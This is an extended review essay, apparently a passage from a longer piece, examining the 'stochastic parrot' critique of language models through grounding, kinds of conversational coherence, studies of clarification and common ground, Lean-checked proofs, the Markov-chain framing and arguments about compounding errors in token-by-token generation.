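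This works best where a program checks the answer. When human raters judge the answers, training rewards the ones they believe, so a state that tracked common opinion would survive as well as one that tracked the truth. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, also asks how this differs from engineers tuning a simple industrial controller until its internal states guide it to success. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept the comparison, since they don't claim that a grounded system understands anything or has a mind. But *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that reference is the relevant kind of grounding, but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

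Many models now also train on images, so for them the premise that they train only on form is false. Bender and Koller had already considered a model trained on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photos, and said it could not answer "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" But they thought a system could conceivably learn meaning from data that connect the words to the pictures, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers want to convey.

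This makes the limit a matter of degree rather than an impossibility. A captioned photo of a dog links words to something outside language, though it reveals little about why anyone wrote the caption. Coelho Mollo and Millière think images matter less than either side supposes, because a model could learn only patterns among pixels. Connecting a language model to a robot that carries out its commands also doesn't by itself make the model's words refer to anything. They see more promise in recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training links what the system sees to what it does and whether the action succeeds.

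### How much a learner can get from form

Even for a model trained only on text, the conclusion depends on how much can be inferred from text. Bender and Koller cite evidence that Dutch-speaking children who watch German television don't learn German from it, and that infants in an English-speaking environment learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when they heard them from a person in the room but not from a screen. Bender repeated this point in a later talk about synthetic text in medicine. But Mandarin sounds are form, so the infants who heard them from a screen failed to learn form from form. Language models learn form from form very well, so the infants' failure is a poor guide to what a model can learn.

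In another of the paper's thought experiments, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no examples of inputs and outputs, and then has to run a program. Colleagues pointed out that public code is full of unit tests, in which programmers state what a piece of code should return. A line such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" contains some information about what assigning a value does. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could learn meaning this way, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret the tests.

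Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out the most a learner could gain from such hints. Their imaginary learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the answer is always correct. After a finite number of questions, it must build a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't ask anything, must then use these representations to tell whether two expressions are equal in any context where both are valid.

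If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic, the learner can succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, stops at the first one that has the same value as the expression, and represents the expression by that string's position. Expressions with equal values therefore get the same number.

The learner can fail when values depend on context, as with variables in code or pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small languages, each with a secret limit M that may be infinite. Programs in these languages test whether some number n is less than M. Suppose the learner asks whether "n < M" equals "True" for the numbers n₁, n₂, ..., n_q, in increasing order, and the answer is yes every time. M could be infinite, but it could also be n_q + 1. These two languages give the same answers to all of the learner's questions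 but different answers for every n greater than n_q, so no finite number of questions can rule out the wrong one.

This proves impossibility, but the proof depends little on the difference between text and the world. Someone who could run these programs only a finite number of times would also be unable to tell an infinite limit from a very large one. The standard also allows no mistakes. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a fixed maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty questions for a maximum of a million. They expect a similar result to hold for natural language but say they haven't proved one. The theorem therefore supports the "cannot" in Bender and Koller's conclusion only on a very strict reading, and gives little reason to expect errors in ordinary use.

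Piantadosi and Hill are more hopeful about how much can be learned from text. They argue that physicists can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity produced that movement, and that a model might similarly learn human concepts from the text they produced. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick that fit this idea. GPT-3 was given a few small grids made of text characters, with direction words matched to positions, and could then apply such words to new grids, even rotated ones. It did similarly well at giving numerical codes for colour names whose codes it had not been shown.

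The prompts in these experiments supplied a few links between words and positions or colours, so pretraining alone did not produce the results. But a few links would not have been enough unless the model had already learned how the words relate to one another. An octopus that had learned these relations might need to see only a few labelled objects before it could name many others. Coelho Mollo and Millière caution that some mapping exists between almost any two structures, so a match alone is not enough for reference.

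### What the argument would mean for coherence

If the argument is sound and a model trained only on text can't learn what its words mean, then the model doesn't understand the conversation. But that wouldn't show how long the conversation can stay coherent. Staying coherent means fitting one part of a text to another, for example by keeping a character's name the same or not contradicting a promise made two hundred messages earlier. Bender and Koller already grant that the octopus can make internally coherent small talk, and they set no limit on how long it can continue.

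The octopus O fails because the bear is new to it, and the bear could appear in the third message or the three-thousandth. A longer conversation gives more chances for something new to come up, but length itself doesn't cause the failure. To conclude that a system without meaning will lose coherence, one must also assume that it can stay consistent about new material only if it knows what the words refer to.

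Potts, Icard and colleagues came close to this premise in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), where they wrote that the best models of the time kept lapsing into a kind of incoherence that suggested they were "merely 'stochastic parrots'". They then asked whether the lapses were inherent, and concluded that scepticism about future models might be premature. As with the altered test items, if lapses are evidence for the description, long stretches without them must be evidence against it. Bender and Koller's own argument doesn't use such evidence, so a model could write a consistent novel and, by their definition, understand none of it.

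## Whether coherence lies in the text or in the reader

Potts, Icard and colleagues assumed that a model's text can be coherent or incoherent in itself when they took incoherent lapses as a sign of a stochastic parrot. Bender and colleagues had argued against this assumption under the heading "Coherence in the Eye of the Beholder", which leads up to their description of the parrot. They first concede that a transformer's output can seem fluent and even coherent over whole paragraphs, and give GPT-3's profile of Dmitry Utkin as an example. The extremism researchers who obtained the profile reported that every example they printed came from their first or second try, so it was not selected from hundreds of attempts.

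Bender and colleagues then explain why they write "seemingly coherent". People understand coherence by recognizing what a speaker believes and intends in a given situation. A language model has no beliefs or intentions to recognize. But readers tend to find meaning and intent in any text in a language they know, so the coherence comes from the readers. Bender and colleagues conclude that if one side of an exchange has no meaning, the other side's grasp of the implicit meaning is "an illusion".

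The claim in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" about how people understand coherence is plausible. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Jerry Hobbs discussed the sentences "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He likes spinach." Most readers notice that something is wrong and then try to fix it, perhaps by supposing that Istanbul is famous for its spinach. They supply this detail, which isn't in the text, because they are looking for a reason why anyone would put the two sentences together.

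However, this claim is about how people detect coherence, while the conclusion is about where coherence lies. A notice that gives a shop's closing day as Monday at the top and Tuesday at the bottom contradicts itself whether a shopkeeper or a program wrote it. A reader needs to know English to find the contradiction, but doesn't need to assume anything about what the writer wanted.

The argument also applies to human writing. On Bender and colleagues' account, readers interpret a novel with the help of a picture of its author, so they supply part of its coherence too. A novelist had intentions, so the reader's picture can be accurate, whereas any picture of a model's intentions is wrong if the model has none. How much this difference matters depends on how far a text's coherence relies on the reader's picture of its author, which varies among the several things people call "coherence."

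### Five kinds of coherence

A text can be fluent, with grammatical and natural wording in each sentence, and still lack links between its sentences. Linguists call these links coherence relations. One sentence may explain another, contrast with it or describe what happened next. Hobbs defined these relations mostly by what a reader can infer from the content of the sentences. William Mann and Sandra Thompson, who published a longer list in the 1980s, also included the writer's intended effect. In their scheme, a passage is evidence for a claim if the writer included it to strengthen the reader's belief in the claim. A model's sentences can easily have links of Hobbs's kind, but some of Mann and Thompson's relations strictly require a writer who wants something.

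Consistency of facts means that no part of a text contradicts another. Pursuit of a goal means that successive turns bring some result closer, such as a finished travel plan. Common ground is the mutual knowledge that Bender and colleagues say human conversation relies on. According to the psychologist Herbert Clark, people build it through "grounding", which here means giving each other evidence that they have understood well enough for their current purpose. (This differs from the grounding of words in the world, which Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss.)

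A six-turn conversation can have all five properties. Lena asks a chatbot for a main course for six people that she can make the night before, and mentions that her brother is allergic to nuts. The chatbot suggests a lentil lasagne because it keeps well overnight. Lena likes the idea and says she will use the big tin. The chatbot asks how many portions the tin holds. Lena says eight and asks for a shopping list. The chatbot gives her a list for eight portions and adds that it contains no nuts, so it is safe for her brother.

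Any one of the properties can fail while the other four hold:

| Property | A change that makes only this property fail | What a person needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The list begins "Lentil two can, tomato of six" | Knowledge of the language |
| Links between sentences | The chatbot suggests lasagne "because Saturday comes after Friday" | The meanings of the sentences and some knowledge of cooking |
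| Consistency of facts | The chatbot adds that the list is safe for her sister, who has the allergy | The transcript |
| Pursuit of a goal | Instead of a list, Lena gets an accurate short history of lasagne | A statement of the goal, which Lena gave |
| Common ground | The chatbot never asks about the tin, and its list is for twelve portions but doesn't give the number | What each party took "the big tin" to mean |

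The failure of common ground is the only one that can't be seen in the transcript. Lena will discover it when she has one and a half times as much food as the tin can hold. If the chatbot had guessed eight, the list would have been right, but she and the chatbot still wouldn't have established which size she meant.

A reader can check the chatbot's fluency, its consistency and most of the links between its sentences without knowing what it intended. It's also easy to check whether the conversation serves a goal, because the goal is Lena's. But common ground in Clark's full sense requires two parties with beliefs, so if a model has no beliefs, it can't share common ground with anyone, however well the conversation goes. Observers can still count the outward signs of common ground. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) looks at whether partners settle on shared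 names for things, and whether they clarify and repair more when they can't see the same scene.

### What readers supply

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, is the best-known program that seemed coherent partly because of its readers. In its most famous version, it played a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords and applied a rule for the highest-ranking one, often turning the sentence into a question and "my" into "your". If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on", or returned to an earlier sentence it had saved because it contained the word "my". Users could take the return to an earlier sentence as a sign that ELIZA remembered what mattered to them.

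Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can appear to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has some purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum stressed that it is the patient who makes this assumption, a point close to the one Bender and colleagues made 55 years later.

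ELIZA is good evidence that readers can supply almost all the coherence of a conversation. It doesn't follow that they do so with every program, since ELIZA couldn't have written Lena's shopping list. To estimate the reader's share with current models, researchers have counted grounding acts, the moves people use to establish that they understand each other. David Traum's list, which appears in *Conversational Grounding* (2024), includes introducing information, acknowledging it, repairing it and asking the other person to repair it. The information becomes common ground once the other person acknowledges it, in words or implicitly.

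Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for donations. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or persuader, they had GPT-3.5 write the next message from the conversation so far. On average, its messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act, such as a follow-up question or a request for clarification. In emotional support, people asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 11%. People asked for clarification in 3%, and GPT-3.5 never did. When a student said she was the leader of her class, rather like a president, her teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 told her that being the leader was a big responsibility.

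Shaikh and colleagues found that training on instructions did not improve grounding and that training on human preferences made it worse. This may be because people who compare two answers to a single message have little reason to prefer the one that asks a question. When the team prompted GPT-3.5 to improve its grounding, its follow-up questions in emotional support rose to 42% of messages, well above the human rate, but its clarifying questions rose only from zero to about 1%.

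A later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), analysed logs of people using chatbots. Models clarified in 2% of their turns and users in 6% of theirs, and users asked almost sixteen times as many follow-up questions. In 45% of their turns, models gave more than the user had asked for. The clarification and follow-up figures compare models with their users, not with human assistants. In another dataset, where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2% of turns. Chatbots and human assistants differed more clearly in how often users corrected a misunderstanding, which they did in 18% of their turns with chatbots and 3% with a person. Even this difference may partly reflect harder requests, because the tasks in the datasets differed.

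The 2025 study also introduced RIFTS, a test made from about 1,700 opening messages by real users, such as "I need to remove a heart". A model gets a point for asking a suitable question when the message needs one, or for answering directly when it doesn't. Seven models averaged 23%, below the 33% that guessing would give. They scored 96% on messages that needed no question and about 2% on the others.

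The test depends on correctly identifying which messages need a clarifying question. To do this, Shaikh and colleagues trained another model to predict how users would continue. It did only modestly better than chance overall, although the team kept only messages for which it had predicted correctly. The test counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing a clarifying question, but many people would rather have an answer. When the team used the same predictions to decide when to prompt a small Llama model to ask a question, the Llama model's score rose to 54%. The low scores therefore came at least partly from the models' tendency not to ask questions, rather than from an inability to produce them.

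A system can ask questions without building common ground. ELIZA asked them constantly and made almost no use of the answers. Shaikh and colleagues treat grounding acts as indirect evidence and say their terminology does not imply that models understand. More questions might even increase the share of coherence that the reader supplies. *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises the possibility that people who answer a chatbot's clarifying questions feel better understood and then check its answers less carefully.

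Better evidence comes from how a model responds when a user challenges it. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models about 5,100 arithmetic problems, half of them unsolvable, then challenged each reply by asking "Are you sure?", asking whether the particular answer was correct, or suggesting that it should be 36. On the solvable problems, GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers but also over 70% of its wrong ones. A version of DeepSeek's R1 corrected most of its wrong answers but abandoned between 31% and 43% of its correct ones, so neither model was very good at correcting its wrong answers while keeping its correct ones.

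The models showed a different weakness on the unsolvable problems. All five gave an inappropriate answer to more than half of them. By a rough automatic count, 60% of GPT-4o's wrong responses mentioned the flaw in the question but still gave an answer. A reader who sees the flaw mentioned may reasonably think the model has taken it into account.

Bender and colleagues support their claim about intentions with experiments by Clark and his coauthors. In one of these, from 1986, Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had pairs of people match pictures that had no obvious names. Over several rounds, the pairs replaced long descriptions with short labels. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this experiment with people and GPT-5.2. In each of four rounds, one partner described twelve baskets in order, and the other had to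 find them and put them in the same order.

Human pairs improved from 80% correct to over 90% while using fewer words, with one pair ending up calling a basket the "scary rodent". GPT-5.2 pairs fell from 92% to 77%. They used about three times as many words as human pairs in the first round, and their descriptions never got much shorter. When GPT-5.2 gave descriptions to a person, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points a round. When a person gave descriptions to GPT-5.2, the pair needed far more words and turns than two people did. Some people who asked GPT-5.2 for clarification eventually gave up.

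Zeng and colleagues went too far in concluding that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground". They had turned off the model's reasoning, the working it can write out before it answers. In a few extra runs with reasoning on, accuracy stayed between 83% and 100% and finished at 92% or higher, although the descriptions were still long. Some errors in the main experiment also came from describing the baskets in the wrong order, not from failing to agree on names. Zeng and colleagues mention an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which pairs of models became more accurate over fifty rounds and used more consistent descriptions. Human-model pairs did poorly there too, so the difficulty may lie mainly in how models work with people.

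A smooth conversation can mislead readers when its content is unreliable. In *What Kinds of Conversations Can You Have With a Parrot?*, the computer scientist Peter Mawhorter (2026) imagines asking a parrot for investment advice. The conversation might break down because the parrot runs out of phrases, or the advice might be bad because its phrases have nothing to do with finance. A parrot with billions of phrases would rarely break down, but its advice could still be bad. Mawhorter criticizes language models, but he thinks such a parrot's choice of phrase might sometimes depend on the facts the user describes. He objects that users can't tell when it does.

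### What the text contains

The same readers find some fluent texts more coherent than others, so readers can't be supplying all the coherence themselves. In *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation*, Deng, Kuleshov and Rush (2022) asked people whether the sections of biomedical articles came in a sensible order. Real articles scored 0.87 out of 1. Articles from four language models scored between 0.50 and 0.88, although the models made few word-level errors.

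Deng and colleagues also measured the order of sections without human judges. They trained a classifier to label each section by type, such as "background" or "personal life", and estimated from real articles how often each type follows another. For an article whose sections have types z₁, z₂, ..., z_M, they calculated

exp(−(1/M) × Σ log P(z_m | z_{m−1})),

where P(z_m | z_{m−1}) is the probability that a section of type z_m follows one of type z_{m−1}. They call this number latent perplexity. It is low when the sections follow each other as they usually do in real articles, and high when the article contains unlikely transitions, such as two background sections in a row.

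Increasing GPT-2 from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters lowered its ordinary perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of error in predicting the next word, from 15.8 to 12.0. But latent perplexity, which here reflects how well a text's sections are ordered, stayed at about 5.5, compared with 4.8 for real articles. GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, so this result is weak evidence about current models. It matters here because it treats incoherence as something a calculation can find in a text, and if incoherence can be in the text, coherence can be too.

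Latent perplexity only measures whether the order of sections is typical. An article with an original but sensible structure would score badly, and one that was about a different person in every section could score well. The metric also uses human writing as its standard, but calculating it requires no guess about what the author intended.

Computer programs are a stricter test of coherence. If a model writes a function that needs two inputs, then calls it with three in another file, the program will fail when it reaches that call, if a compiler hasn't already rejected it. ELIZA's users could assume that an odd reply had a purpose, but no such assumption would make this program run. A long program that runs and passes thorough tests must be consistent across many files, though it may still do something other than what the user wanted.

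Mathematical proofs require even more consistency. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Every step must follow from definitions, axioms and earlier steps according to fixed rules, and Lean rejects a proof if even one step is unjustified. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that an internal version of its model Astra had produced on long-standing problems, each with a proof in Lean. On October 6, the company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems.

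Many of these manuscripts have not passed Lean's check. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised fourteen others. A proof with a sign error can still read well, so the warning that readers may see coherence where there is none applies fully to the unchecked manuscripts. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI had already acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

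The coherence of the proofs that did pass is much harder to attribute to readers. The model failed on many other problems, which affects how reliable it is but not whether a checked proof is consistent. Checking a proof doesn't show how the model produced it, though. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, wants people to treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model. If the proofs took many rounds of trial and correction, the finished text would be just as consistent, but it would be weaker evidence that the model stays consistent on its own.

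People also have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about. If someone defines a term slightly wrongly, Lean will accept a proof of something else. Lean also doesn't check where ideas come from. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

A defender of the phrase can accept the checked proofs and reply that a correct proof is still not an act of communication, because nobody tells anybody anything when Lean accepts a file. A formal proof also leaves nothing implicit, whereas Bender and colleagues' conclusion is about implicit meaning, which a listener must infer from what the speaker probably wants. They quote the writer Maggie Nelson, "Words change depending on who speaks them," and add that accountability helps determine what words mean.

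OpenAI's practice fits this reply. In its August announcement, the company credits the mathematical arguments to its system, but its staff "take responsibility for their correctness". Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the mathematicians who advised the company on the October release also think people remain responsible for the machine-written arguments they publish. On this view, the people at OpenAI, rather than the system, assert the theorems, much as an author who uses a calculator asserts the sums.

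The reply protects the claim about communication by separating it from coherence, though Bender and colleagues had derived their claim about coherence from it. If a proof can be consistent without communicating anything, then a model's lack of communicative intent is no reason to expect its text to contradict itself, however long the text gets. It is some reason to expect trouble like Lena's with the tin, where the right answer depends on something she knows and hasn't said.

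## What predicting one token at a time rules out

Producing text one token at a time, without going back, does not limit how well the parts of the text fit together, though it may seem that a language model working this way must become incoherent, like someone telling a story without knowing how it ends. The limits come from the errors a model makes along the way and from what its training fails to teach it.

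### The chain rule

Call the tokens of a text x₁, x₂, ..., x_n. The probability of the whole text is

P(x₁, ..., x_n) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × ... × P(x_n | x₁, ..., x_{n−1}),

where P(x₂ | x₁) is the probability that the second token is x₂, given that the first is x₁. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for every distribution over texts. With three tokens it is easy to see why. P(x₂ | x₁) is by definition P(x₁, x₂) / P(x₁), and P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) is P(x₁, x₂, x₃) / P(x₁, x₂). Multiply these by P(x₁), and everything cancels except P(x₁, x₂, x₃).

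The rule doesn't depend on how anyone wrote the text. A novelist might start with the last chapter and revise everything ten times, but there is still some probability that her next novel will begin with "It", and some probability that "was" will follow if it does. A machine that picked one word at a time according to all these probabilities would produce the same novels as she would, equally often. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept this, although they criticize how models learn. So Bender and colleagues' statement that a model joins up language using "probabilistic information" about how it combines doesn't by itself distinguish the model's text from the novelist's.

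Next-token probabilities also have to reflect what may come later. Suppose a story has reached "She put her hand in the bowl and took out", and the next two words will be "an apple" with probability 0.5, "an orange" with 0.2 or "a pear" with 0.3. The next token is then "an" with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and "a" with probability 0.3. If the program samples "an", the probability of "apple" rises to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71, and the probability of "orange" rises to about 0.29. Over many stories, the fruits still appear in the right proportions. For example, the probability of "an apple" is 0.7 × (0.5 / 0.7) = 0.5.

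None of this requires the model to choose a fruit before it writes the article. After "an", it can still choose between "apple" and "orange". The model might even have arrived at 0.7 by learning how often "an" appears in sentences like this one, with no internal state that represents any fruit. Researchers have to examine models' internal activity to find out whether they sometimes select a later word in advance.

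The chain rule guarantees that the right probabilities exist, but a network still has to calculate them. Suppose a text gives the product of two ten-digit numbers and then shows the working. To get the first digits right, the network must do the whole multiplication before writing anything. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, pointed out that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, so a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one if the answers are equally long. He considered this a fundamental flaw.

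It is much less of a problem if the model writes out its working first, because each intermediate result becomes part of the context and can be used in the next step. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical results showing that transformers are more expressive when they write out intermediate steps. Assistants that produce pages of working before answering a hard question spend more computation on it, though still one token at a time. Another approach keeps the extra steps out of the text. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained models to feed their internal states back into themselves several times before producing certain tokens, and to use those passes to predict the tokens that came next. These models did substantially better than ordinary ones on mazes and Sudoku, so the usual procedure leaves room for improvement on problems that need foresight.

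### Markov chains and lookup tables

People who dismiss language models sometimes call them Markov chains. A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its present state. If the state is the last word or two, the process is an n-gram model, and its text soon wanders off topic. But the state can also be everything in the context window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) proves that, with this definition of the state, every language model with a finite vocabulary and a finite window is a Markov chain. The present window determines the probabilities of the next token. The program then adds a token, dropping the oldest one if the window is full, and the new window is the next state.

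Zekri and colleagues' smallest example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of up to three tokens. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible windows, so the whole model fits in a table with 14 rows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 1,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ full windows, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. For GPT-3, they estimate about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text, so a table of counts would be almost entirely empty.

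Most of those windows are gibberish that no model needs to handle. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) counts only plausible text and estimates the number of windows at about T × b^(K−1), where T is the size of the vocabulary, K is the length of the window and b is the number of tokens that could plausibly come next. Even if b were only 2, a window of 1,000 tokens would allow about 10³⁰⁵ plausible texts. No table could hold them all, so a model has to calculate the probabilities instead of looking them up, and calling it a Markov chain doesn't explain how it does that.

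One theorem about Markov chains does seem to bear on long conversations. Zekri and colleagues show that if a model goes on writing forever, the probabilities of its possible windows approach fixed values that don't depend on the prompt. Eventually, it forgets what anyone asked. After n tokens, the remaining influence of the prompt is at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows written so far and ε is the smallest probability of getting from any full window to any other in K tokens. In their toy model, this took about 300 steps at an ordinary level of randomness and about 30 at a higher one. When the sampling strongly favoured likely tokens, a million steps were not enough.

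For a real model the bound is almost useless. The probabilities of reaching all the possible windows add up to 1, so the smallest can't exceed 1 divided by the number of windows. With 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, ε is at most 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹, and the theorem guarantees noticeable forgetting only after roughly 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ windows of text. Zekri and colleagues set ε to one in a million when they compare models, which is far more than a window of this size allows. A model may forget a promise much sooner, once the promise drops out of the window, but a bigger window or a file of notes can delay this. Any computer with a finite memory is a Markov chain in the same sense, because its next state depends on its present one.

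LeCun also told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a language model ends up as "a giant lookup table essentially". He reasoned that developers can train a model on the questions most people ask, but that there are too many other possible prompts to cover, and the model may produce nonsense on those. He mentioned questions that a model answered well until someone translated a few of the words into another language. This is a reasonable worry about how far training carries over to new prompts, but a literal lookup table would fail on nearly all long prompts, including ordinary ones, because almost every long prompt is new.

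In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary lookup table, which philosophers call "Blockhead", to argue that intelligent behaviour doesn't prove intelligence. Suppose programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When a user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies would be coherent from beginning to end. It would use the user's name correctly, do what it had said it would do and finish its jokes, even though it only searches a list. Any intelligence in the conversations belongs to the programmers who wrote them.

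Blockhead, Ned Block's imagined program that looks up its replies in a stored list of conversations, shows that coherent behaviour alone doesn't settle what produces it. A long, consistent conversation is therefore not enough by itself to infer understanding. However, Blockhead can't be built, because the number of conversations it would have to store grows exponentially with their length. Even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ texts of a hundred tokens. A program that stays coherent about new material for thousands of tokens must be using something more compact than a list of conversations. That could be a general procedure, a large stock of phrases with rules for adapting them, or a mixture, and neither Block's argument nor this calculation is enough to determine which.

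### How errors add up

LeCun is also the best-known advocate of an argument that long outputs are bound to go wrong. Each new token, he told the Lex Fridman Podcast, has some probability of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If each step avoids this with the same probability p, independently of the others, a run of n steps succeeds with probability

P(success) = pⁿ.

The run has an even chance of success when pⁿ = 0.5, which means n = log 0.5 / log p. That is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. A model would need an error rate of no more than about one in 144,000 tokens to have an even chance of writing 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, without leaving the set.

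The algebra is right, and LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies two more: that the error rate is the same at every position, and that the model can never recover from an error. ("Autoregressive" means that each token depends on the earlier ones.) These assumptions do different amounts of work, which is easier to see in a more general formula. Let e_i be the probability that the answer goes irreparably wrong at step i, given that it hasn't done so before. Then

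P(success) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × ... × (1 − e_n).

This is the chain rule again, so it holds whether or not errors are independent. Success declines exponentially only if e_i stays around a fixed level. If e_i falls quickly enough, the product levels off above zero. For example, if e_i starts at 1% and shrinks as 1/i², the success rate stays above 98% however long the text becomes.

There are reasons to expect e_i to fall. The start of an answer leaves many possibilities open, and later tokens often just fill in what it has settled. Arbuzov and Dong (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite studies in which only 5% to 10% of tokens really depended on distant context. They propose separate error rates for these "key" tokens and for the rest:

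P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where k is the number of key tokens. They expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates, and k to grow more slowly than the text.

Their conclusion depends almost entirely on that slower growth. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 5% are key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the other tokens are never wrong. The whole text will be correct with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The average error rate per token is 0.05%, and the simple formula with that rate also gives 61%. Concentrating the errors in a fixed share of the tokens therefore doesn't change the exponential decline. The decline would slow if most of the text's important choices came early. That might be true of a proof once its author has found the main idea, but it probably isn't true of a conversation in which the user keeps raising new subjects.

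The error rate can also rise as a text gets longer, because each new sentence in a story has more earlier sentences to contradict. If a sentence had one chance in 100,000 of contradicting any particular earlier one, the story would have an even chance of still being consistent after about 370 sentences, but less than a 1% chance after 1,000. The chance of consistency would fall faster than exponentially. Long texts would also get worse if a model became less accurate at finding details as its context window filled.

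Some errors occur because the model lacks information. Majumdar (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that every task has a ceiling on reliability that no model can exceed. More context would close part of the gap between this ceiling and perfect reliability, and the rest comes from ambiguity in the task. No model could have known the size of Lena's tin, but it could have asked. Majumdar expects token-by-token generation to lower the ceiling further, at a rate that depends on how strongly the output tokens are related. On this account too, the rate of decline depends on the task as well as the model.

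The assumption that errors can't be repaired is the weakest of the three for ordinary prose. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports a test in which a Llama 3 model was given the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model's continuation included a correction, which stated that this was not true and that he ran Facebook. The model did not correct the error every time, and sometimes carried on with Zuckerberg in charge of another company. One example proves little about how often models correct themselves, but it shows that a false statement in the context can make a correction more likely.

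A mistake can also make further mistakes more likely. A model that annotates a chess game might write that White has lost the queen when the queen is still on the board. If the next comments follow from that one, they will be consistent with each other but wrong about the game. LeCun's supporters add that such a text is unlike anything in the training data, because chess books seldom make this kind of mistake. In the LessWrong discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a commenter accepts that long outputs drift away from the training text but denies that they must therefore be incoherent or false, since they may just be new.

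Miranda suggests a simple model of recovery, in which a run is either on track or off it and can move both ways. Suppose it leaves the track with probability 1% at each step and returns with probability 10%. In the long term it will be on track 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, of the time, so the success rate levels off instead of falling to zero. This is a proposal for an experiment, not a result. It suits a calculation, where only the final number has to be right, better than a leaflet, where a wrong dose on page one is still a failure if the run later recovers.

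Checking changes the calculation even more. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. A single attempt at the whole task would have a 0.004% chance of success, so if a program could check only the finished result, the model would need about 23,000 attempts on average. If the program could check every step and let the model redo the bad ones, the model would need only about 1,010 steps in total at the same error rate. This works only if the program detects the errors and a second try has a fresh chance of succeeding, but proofs and computer code often meet both conditions.

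Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, trained small transformers to find paths through graphs and to flag their own errors by producing a special "abort" token after any step between two unlinked points. When the token appeared, separate software discarded the attempt and started again from the prompt. This improved reliability on graphs, mazes and number puzzles. An illegal step is easy to recognize because the graph shows that the link is missing, but a legal step towards a dead end would be harder to recognize.

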